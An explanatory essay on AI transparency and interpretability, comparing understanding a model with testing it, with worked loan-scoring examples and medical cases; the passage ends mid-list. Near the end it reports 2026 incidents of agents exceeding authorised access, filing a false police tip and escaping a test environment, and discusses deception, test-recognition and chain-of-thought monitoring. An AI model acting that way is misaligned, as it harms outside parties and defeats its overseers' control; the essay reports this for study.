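# Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems: Trust, Auditing, Modification and the Risk of Imitation

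## What transparency, explanation and trust mean for AI systems

Transparency and explainability concern how much people can learn about how an AI system works and why it produces its outputs. Lenders use AI to score applicants, US courts use it to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and much of the public now asks chatbots questions. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which developers fit to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Anyone who wants to know what rule a model follows has to work it out afterwards, and nobody has fully done this for the largest models.

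Many people think that nobody can trust an AI system, audit it or change it in a controlled way without first understanding it. Others reply that people depend on many things they do not understand, and that good testing is enough. Developers also worry that whatever they reveal may help a rival reverse-engineer and imitate the system.

### Open about what, and closed for what reason

Transparency means that a particular audience can get information about how a system works or how its developers made it. This includes information about the model, such as how it turns an income into a credit score and why it refused a particular applicant. It also includes information about the organisation behind the model, such as where the data came from, what tests the developer ran and who answers for mistakes. A lender can disclose one kind of information without the other. For example, it could publish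 its scoring formula but nothing about its data, or publish its data sources, test results and complaints procedure for a model that no one at the firm can interpret.

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for organisational questions and "interpretability" for questions about the model, while acknowledging that the field has no agreed definitions. Interpretability is best treated as the degree to which a person can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, so even an entirely public model can be hardly interpretable.

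Systems are also opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes deliberate secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that even a system's makers cannot understand. A company may hide its formula to protect its profits or to stop applicants from gaming it, and disclosure would end that kind of opacity. If the formula is public but the reader doesn't know the mathematics, a course or a hired expert might help. Neither disclosure nor expertise helps much when the system is too complex for experts to understand.

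The usual term for an opaque system, "black box", doesn't distinguish these cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary ones. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, while a deep neural network is one because of its complexity, even if its owner publishes all its parameters.

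### A loan model small enough to read

An invented example helps to fix the remaining terms. A lender knows each applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and years in employment. Its model computes a score z:

z = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years employed

The score, z, is the log-odds of approval, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal. The lender converts z to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.5, which is the same as a z of zero or more. An example applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 2 years in work.

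| Part of the score | Calculation | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.0 |
| Income | 0.05 × 40 | +2.0 |
| Debt | −0.10 × 20 | −2.0 |
| Years employed | 0.20 × 2 | +0.4 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

A z of −0.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.354, so the lender refuses.

The four fixed numbers in the formula are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. A neural network consists of many sums of roughly this kind, stacked in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers. Large language models have billions of weights, and a model is called "open-weight" if its developer publishes them. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes a particular input, so they change from input to input. Researchers can also intervene on activations, for example by steering, which means adding a chosen direction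 to them while the model runs in order to change its behaviour.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have recently improved language models' performance considerably by letting them generate intermediate steps before the final answer. The text of those steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can also be examined. It is much easier to read than a list of activations because it consists of ordinary words. But the network generates the trace in the same way as it generates the answer, and evidence is needed to establish whether the trace reports the computation that led to the answer.

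### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The loan model is inherently interpretable because its own structure can serve as the explanation of what it does. Rudin describes such models as constrained in form, for instance by using few variables, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She offers no all-purpose definition, because what helps a reader in one field may not help in another. A simple form does not guarantee a readable model, since most people could not follow a formula like the lender's if it had a thousand terms. Interpretability also depends on the audience, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* A specialist may be comfortable with a small network of conditional probabilities where a lay reader would want a short list of weighted factors.

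When nobody can read a model directly, the alternative is a post hoc explanation, computed after the fact. An explanation here is a statement to a person of why the model gave a particular output. It can be easy to follow but wrong about the model, so it must be tested separately for faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the output. Suppose incomes in the lender's city vary by postcode. A rule that refuses certain postcodes might then reproduce most of the lender's refusals, even though the model has never used a postcode. Rudin makes this point about criminal-risk models, where an explanation could cite a defendant's race and match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

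LIME and SHAP are two widely used post hoc methods that assign a number to each feature of a single case. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the case with some parts switched off, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's weights are the explanation, and they hold only near the original case. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the prediction away from the model's average prediction. This effect can depend on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be added. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only this averaging meets three conditions: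 the numbers sum to the actual prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows when the model changes never gets a smaller number. The exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of features grows, so practical versions approximate it.

For a linear model whose features vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Say the lender's average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 15 and 4 years in work, which gives an average z of 0.8. The refused applicant's contributions are then −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt and −0.4 for years employed. These add up to −1.4, which brings z from 0.8 to −0.6, as before. Income was the strongest point in the applicant's favour in the table above, but here it counts against them. Both calculations are correct, because the table compares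 the applicant with someone who earns nothing, while SHAP compares them with the average applicant. A list of contributions therefore means little to a reader who does not know the baseline.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, without listing contributions. For example, the applicant might be told, "With debt of 14 thousand, you would have been approved." (The applicant's score is 0.6 short, and each thousand of debt lowers it by 0.1.) Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people subject to automated decisions understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. They argue that none of these aims requires the lender to convey the model's internal logic.

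The method involves a hidden choice, though, because an income of 52 or 5 years in work would also have brought approval. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters the facts as little as possible, but a thousand in debt and a year in employment have no common unit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this as a key difficulty, since the scales of different features rarely map onto one another. In raw numbers, the smallest change is in employment (3, against 6 for debt and 12 for income), which the applicant can achieve only by waiting. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals, chosen in light of the person's circumstances. That seems right, but it leaves whoever writes the explanation with a good deal of discretion.

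### Levels of access

Access lets people examine an AI system for themselves instead of relying on the explanations an organisation gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that people now commonly use when they discuss audits.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs to the system and studying the outputs |
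| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information too, such as certain activations or the probabilities behind an output |
| De facto white-box | Running any analysis on the model indirectly, with no way to copy its weights |
| White-box | Inspecting weights, activations and gradients (how the output responds to small changes), and fine-tuning, which means training the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Reading about development and deployment: code, documentation, training data, internal test results |

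Outside-the-box access corresponds to transparency about the organisation, while the other levels correspond to transparency about the model. It is separate from the other levels, not a higher one, because someone can have every weight of a model and know nothing about its training data, or have the complete paperwork and never have run the model. The "de facto" level makes sense for a model with billions of weights, but it would be pointless for the loan model, since anyone who reads its four weights has already copied them.

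Researchers draw the boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists a form of it under grey-box access. According to the same paper, evaluators with black-box access sometimes see the model's chain of thought. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor who reports only "grey-box access", and Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose exactly what access and methods they used.

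### Trust, reliance and warrant

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Annette Baier's distinction that people can feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed when something they merely relied on, such as an alarm clock, fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports a view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". This leaves open whether a credit-scoring model or a chatbot is an agent that people can trust or machinery they can only rely on.

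*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) argues for speaking of trust rather than reliance, because people attribute intentions to AI models even though the models are tools. This argument is about users' psychology and does not establish that feeling betrayed by software is ever appropriate, so a strict reader of Baier could still call the attitude reliance. The most useful part of the account applies whichever term is used.

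On that account, trust always involves risk and concerns a particular expectation, called a contract. A person trusts a model when they believe it can keep to the contract and they accept being vulnerable if it does not. In the account's credit-scoring example, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks being denied a loan they deserved. The officer and the applicant may therefore be deciding whether to trust the same model with quite different things.

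Trust in a model is warranted when the model's actual ability to keep to the contract causes it. Trust that would stay the same if the model got worse has some other cause and is unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a good model because its interface looks professional. The user will not come to harm, but the trust is unwarranted because the user would have trusted a bad model with the same interface just as readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call this trust "well-grounded" because the model does deserve it, so the causal definition is stricter. Researchers could test whether trust meets that definition by measuring it, secretly damaging or improving the model, and measuring again. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, so an explanation that leads a loan officer to distrust a bad model has succeeded.

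Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning, which Jacovi and Miller call "intrinsic" trust, or from its observed behaviour, which they call "extrinsic" trust. A doctor, for example, may earn the first by citing respectable studies and the second by having a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model really reasons and to find that this matches their idea of sound reasoning. A lay person with no idea of what sound reasoning would look like therefore can't gain intrinsic trust in even the simplest model. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only as far as the test cases resemble the cases the model will handle in use. Much of the disagreement between those who want to understand models and those who want to test them is about which kind of trust can be relied on.

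Neither route covers the people around the model. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, suggests making the whole socio-technical context worthy of trust rather than the artifact alone. Jacovi and Miller set aside trust in the developer because they see it as trust between people, placed indirectly. But the refused applicant deals with a lender and perhaps a regulator, and will probably never see a formula, so trust in people may be most of the trust available to them.

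### Four audiences

The value of openness depends on who receives it. A developer already has the weights, data and test records, and wants to find and fix faults, which is hard mainly because the system is complex. An auditor wants to check the developer's claims independently, but can see only what the developer or the law allows. An affected person, such as the applicant, needs to know whether the decision was proper and what to do about it. A competitor wants the product without the cost of developing it. It may try model extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its responses to queries, or distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

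The developer learns nothing from the sentence about a debt of 14. The applicant gets a target from it, the auditor gets a case to check against the lender's stated policy, and the competitor gets one point on the line between the lender's approvals and refusals.

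## The case for understanding a model before trusting or changing it

Three independent arguments support the claim that people must understand a model before they trust, audit or change it. The argument about trust is that a model can pass its tests for bad reasons, and that those reasons determine what it does in new conditions. The argument about auditing is that testing from outside covers too few cases. The argument about change is that only someone who knows which part of a model produces a behaviour can alter that part and predict what else will change.

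### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s medical research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of formula the lender uses. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

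Their reason came from a less accurate model, which learned if-then rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about it. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the hospitals needed to know how asthmatics would fare if sent home, and the data could not show this.

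Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. The test patients came from the same dataset and had received the same care, so rating asthmatics as low-risk improved a model's score. The mistake would have become apparent only after a hospital used the predictions to send asthmatics home.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could see and correct.

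Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too. Caruana believes the old network had also learned such patterns. That is likely, but it is an inference from the data, and no one found the patterns in the network itself.

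The case is persuasive, but reading the rule was not enough to show that it was dangerous. Doctors recognised the danger because they already knew about asthma. A reader without that knowledge might have accepted the rule, or even taken it for a discovery. The reader also has to know what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want a model that counts asthmatics as likely to survive, because under current treatment they are.

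### What a test leaves out

The pneumonia researchers trained their models to predict death, but they needed to predict death without special treatment. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue more generally that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify the problem. A person who can follow the model's reasoning may notice a requirement that nobody thought to include in the tests.

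They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. A lender that wants a fair model, however, can't list every hidden factor that might make its scoring discriminatory. Safety raises the same difficulty, since nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems need no explanation, including those for postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. This is a large concession to those who favour testing, and much of the dispute is then about which systems meet the second condition.

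A model with a good record can also become unreliable when conditions change. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a model can become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment. Caruana and colleagues found a similar weakness by inspecting their own model. Investigating an odd shape in its heart rate curve, they found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the records gave every normal heart rate as zero. If a hospital began to enter the real figures, the model would judge most patients using a part of the curve that wasn't based on any data.

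### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues against relying on a black box with a post hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, it could replace the model. Since it doesn't, it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

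This argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A more modest statement, such as "your debt lowered your score", can be true without being complete. Rudin answers that incomplete explanations often leave out what matters. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. In her example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin accepts, however, that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed the "portable" problem, so by her own account such explanations can help find faults.

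Rudin's other objections concern the people who use a model. COMPAS, the criminal-risk tool, does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects many do not know this. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). Even so, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it.

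Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. This matters because black boxes are usually defended as more accurate. Her best-known example is a model of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Its error rates in that county were similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well and one won a prize.

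Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more than switching algorithms, because it led the researchers to correct the data and abandon false assumptions.

Caruana and colleagues reported results that support the same conclusion. They compared AUC on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

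| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model performed best on the first task and practically tied for best on the second. However, the readmission model is only partly readable because it has over 4,000 terms. A doctor can read the largest contributions to one patient's score, but hardly the entire model. The project's earlier results also show that there can be a real trade-off between accuracy and readability at a particular time. In the 1990s, a hospital that insisted on logistic regression gave up a good deal of accuracy on one of the datasets, and better readable methods arrived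 only later.

Rudin gives a reason to expect such methods to succeed. A finite dataset usually allows many different models to predict about equally well. If this collection of good models, which she calls a Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably contains at least one simple model. A simple, accurate model is therefore likely in many fields but not guaranteed, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. Her examples include no language models, but for images she cites networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. These networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

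She therefore suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence on which the dispute over accuracy depends.

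### Too many inputs to try

An auditor who knows that the lender's model is a weighted sum of three features can work out its four numbers from the scores of four well-chosen applicants, and can then predict the score of any other applicant. An auditor who doesn't know the model's form can't be sure of a fifth applicant's score from those four. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Queries can reveal failures, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none.

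Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model could receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, so auditors have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues report that such testing does not reliably find the failures that typical test sets miss, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

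Testing from outside also treats the product as a single object. A chatbot may consist of a model with input and output filters. If it refuses a dangerous request, an auditor with only black-box access can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. This matters to anyone who later uses the same model without the filter.

A developer who knows what an auditor will ask can also game the test by training the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues note that even without cheating, a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

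Casper and colleagues illustrate what inside access could add with the example of an auditor checking whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Without inside access, the auditor can compare the answers given to self-described liberals and conservatives, but the model might still pander on questions that weren't tested. An auditor with inside access can train a classifier to identify the user's stated politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to that information. This would be better evidence than any list of harmless answers, provided the classifier is good enough to find the information if it is there. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analyses of networks have so far covered simple tasks. Audit experiments can test whether inside access finds more faults in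 practice.

### Changing one part and knowing the rest

The readable pneumonia model works like the lender's formula but has more terms. It adds up 56 of them, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs of features such as age and cancer, and the total is the log-odds of death. A term can be a curve instead of a fixed weight, so the risk from age can stay flat until 50 and then climb. An editor can remove the asthma rule by setting the asthma term to zero and leaving the other 55 unchanged. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

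Setting the asthma term to zero may still understate the risk, since doctors believe asthma raises it. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could instead redraw the term so that asthma increases the predicted risk. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the size of the increase, because the asthmatics in the data had usually received intensive treatment, which makes the data little help in estimating it.

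The loan model allows the same kind of edit. Suppose the lender decides that judging people by their years in employment is unfair to the young, and sets the weight on years in employment to zero. The refused applicant's z falls from −0.6 to −1.0, and the probability of approval falls from 0.354 to 0.269.

| Applicant (income, debt, years employed) | z before | z after | Probability before | Probability after | Decision |
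|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (40, 20, 2) | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.354 | 0.269 | Still refused |
| Average applicant (50, 15, 4) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.690 | 0.500 | Still approved, just |
| Long-serving worker (30, 20, 10) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.622 | 0.182 | Now refused |

Before making the edit, the lender can work out its effect on every other applicant. Each z falls by 0.2 for every year the applicant has worked. An approval becomes a refusal exactly when the old z was at least zero but less than the applicant's total fall, and no refusal becomes an approval. The edit would therefore not help the young applicants it was meant for, and would only make approval harder for everyone else. One remedy is to also add 0.8, the average applicant's contribution from employment, to the starting value. The average score then stays the same, and people with less than four years in work gain. The refused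 applicant's z becomes −0.2, which is higher than before but still a refusal.

All this concerns the model's outputs. If people with long employment do repay more reliably, the edited model will be worse at identifying good borrowers, and the lender will need repayment records to measure how much worse.

A lender using a neural network that nobody can read can't remove the effect of employment by setting a single weight to zero. It can delete the employment column from the data and retrain the model, but any of the weights may change, and the network may recover some of the missing information from age if the data include it. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining a readable model has similar side effects, because the remaining terms shift to make up for a deleted feature they were correlated with. Caruana therefore recommends keeping a troublesome variable such as asthma or race in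 the data during training and editing its effect out afterwards, which the owner of an unreadable model can't do. To find out whose treatment had changed after retraining, the lender would have to run the old and new models on a sample of applicants, which might not include everyone affected.

Casper and colleagues say that an auditor limited to black-box access can offer few repairs. The main one is to train the model on examples of its failures, which may leave the cause in place and introduce new problems. They cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. It is much less certain how far knowledge of a neural network's internals allows edits as clean as the lender's.

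### The same arguments about today's largest models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, applied these arguments to language models. He wrote that developers cannot meaningfully predict or rule out harmful behaviour while they don't understand the mechanisms that produce it. Deception is the hardest case for outside testing, because investigators can't rely on a deceptive model's answers. Amodei compares testing for it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The law also prevents lenders from using models that nobody can interpret for mortgage decisions, because lenders must be able to explain those decisions.

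Amodei wants the equivalent of a medical scan for models, which would detect a wide range of faults before and after treatment, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. In the essay, he does not ask governments to require such scans, because it was not yet clear what a law should specify. He therefore does not go as far as saying that nobody should deploy a model without understanding it, though he calls total ignorance about far more powerful systems "basically unacceptable".

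The concern has grown as models have advanced. In September 2026, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose team stress-tests the company's models, as saying that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He thought auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as ones based on interpretability.

The legal writers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain new capabilities by making AI harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's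 Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

The Hugging Face incident shows why a readable record matters when people ask who was at fault. According to VandeHei and Allen, investigators read one agent's reasoning trace and found that, before continuing, the agent had noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Server logs alone could have shown what the agent did, but the trace is evidence that it had recognized the limit and gone past it. That suggests a different failure by the developer than a badly worded instruction.

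That evidence depends on the quality of the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by a large group of AI researchers, recommends monitoring what models write as they reason, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could stop the method from working. The amount of text is another obstacle. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

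## The case for relying on tests instead of understanding

People often trust machines they don't understand. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first keep checking their pulse gradually come to trust their pacemakers. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses these examples to argue that trust in an AI system should depend on evidence of how it behaves, and that understanding how it works inside is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

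### Shen's ladder

Shen treats an AI system as a tool. It is a function that always returns the same output for the same input, provided that any random numbers it uses count as part of the input. A tool has no motives, so a person deciding whether to trust it only has to predict its behaviour. Like Jacovi and Miller, Shen says that trust always concerns a particular contract. Shen's contracts specify the data the model will meet, the tasks that measure its behaviour and what counts as success. The lender's contract might be that no more than 5% of the people its model approves next year will default. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

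P(success on the contract | behaviour certificates)

A behaviour certificate pairs evidence with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Testers can produce certificates by running the model. For example, if an image classifier labels a photo correctly but mislabels a rotated copy, it will probably mislabel other rotated photos. Certificates can also come from a model's design, such as a proof that the order of the inputs can't affect the output, or from interpretability. Shen mentions an image model that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, which suggests it would fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon. In this scheme, interpretability matters for trust only because it supports predictions like this.

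Shen grades certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness (whether the conclusion follows from the evidence), relevance to the contract, and how easily people can understand them. A mathematical proof might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance, while a test on data kept back from training might score 4 on both. Testers can easily conclude too much, as when developers of early medical models tested them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would work at another.

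The ladder of model access describes what different people are in a position to find out.

| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows of the model but has limited ability to run it | What do the inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Can run the model at will but can't see inside | How does it perform on any task and dataset? |
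| 3 | Can run the model and understand its workings | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

Someone at level 2 can test the model on any task and any data, and so can collect evidence about any contract. Shen concludes that level 2 is enough to evaluate trust and that level 3 is unnecessary. Understanding a model without running it is usually not enough. Programmers test complex software even after reading the code, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a program, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". For some programs, the only way to answer certain questions about their behaviour is to run them.

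Shen judges the two kinds of access by different standards. Shen calls level 2 sufficient "in principle", but admits it can take enormous effort in practice. Shen accepts that understanding alone could also be enough in principle, but rejects it because it falls short on many real problems. Running a model at will often falls short on real problems too. As Shen acknowledges, the lender can't test its model on next year's applicants, so it has to use past applicants and infer the rest. Level 2 therefore gives a tester all the behavioural evidence the available data allow, which may still be too little to warrant trust.

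Shen grants that interpretability helps most in such cases. It requires less data, and it can reveal a problem before anyone has defined exactly what they want from the model. It is also much better at showing where a model will fail than at showing that it will succeed. In the pneumonia project, one bad rule was enough to make the researchers reject the neural networks, but a list of sensible rules would not have shown that a model was accurate.

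Shen also denies that developers need interpretability to repair models. They can find faults by testing, fine-tune the model towards better behaviour and test again. But Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, so this method requires more than the ability to run the model. It also relies on the second round of tests to catch any new problems the repair causes.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

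*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI. It says the best objection comes from Alex John London, who compares such systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. If good trials can justify prescribing these drugs, they could presumably justify using an opaque diagnostic model.

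Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. It finds no convincing case for requiring explanations when a human remains involved in the decision, but it cites fundamental rights and fair procedure in rejecting opaque systems that decide on their own.

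Someone who accepts London's analogy can also argue that the pneumonia project needed a trial more than a readable model. A trial that sent patients home on a network's advice could have exposed the mistake about asthma, but asthmatics might have died. Doctors found the mistake by reading the rule, which put no one at risk.

The analogy with drug trials is weaker when conditions change. A drug trial recruits people like those whom doctors will later treat, and the drug stays the same afterwards. A model may meet different data as soon as a hospital buys new equipment, and its developer may replace it within months. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it may prevent them from working in new settings or worsen the decisions clinicians make with them. A hospital can test a diagnostic model locally and repeat the tests after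 each change, which is expensive but possible. Testing is much harder for an AI agent that carries out open-ended tasks on the internet, because nobody can list the situations it will meet and draw a fair sample of them.

### How much a clean record proves

Even a fair sample provides little evidence about rare failures. If a model fails at a rate p, the probability that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

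| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure would be plenty for a film recommender, but a system that makes a million medical decisions a day could pass them all and still fail a thousand times a day. The bound also applies only if the test cases resemble those the model will meet in use. An attacker searching for a jailbreak chooses inputs deliberately, and can exploit even a very rare failure repeatedly once they find it.

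Understanding a system can sometimes provide a guarantee that tests alone can't. The lender's formula has a positive weight on income, so anyone who reads it knows that a higher income never lowers a score. But nobody can yet get a comparable guarantee against, say, deception by examining the weights of a large language model, so its developer can't avoid the problem of rare failures by inspecting the model instead of testing it.

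The calculation fails if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, as evaluators have observed in some language models. This can happen even if, as Shen assumes, the same input always gives the same output, because the model only needs to detect some difference between test inputs and real ones. Millions of tests without a failure would then reveal little about its behaviour in use. To learn more, evaluators would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, monitor the model after release or look inside it for signs that it recognises a test.

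### Reliability as more than a track record

The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) give a broader account of what makes a system reliable in *Grounds for trust*. They start from computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. On their view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes the next one more likely to be good, whereas a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

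Traditional reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons, because a simulation may depend on something faulty, such as a random-number generator whose numbers aren't random. They list four sources of reliability:

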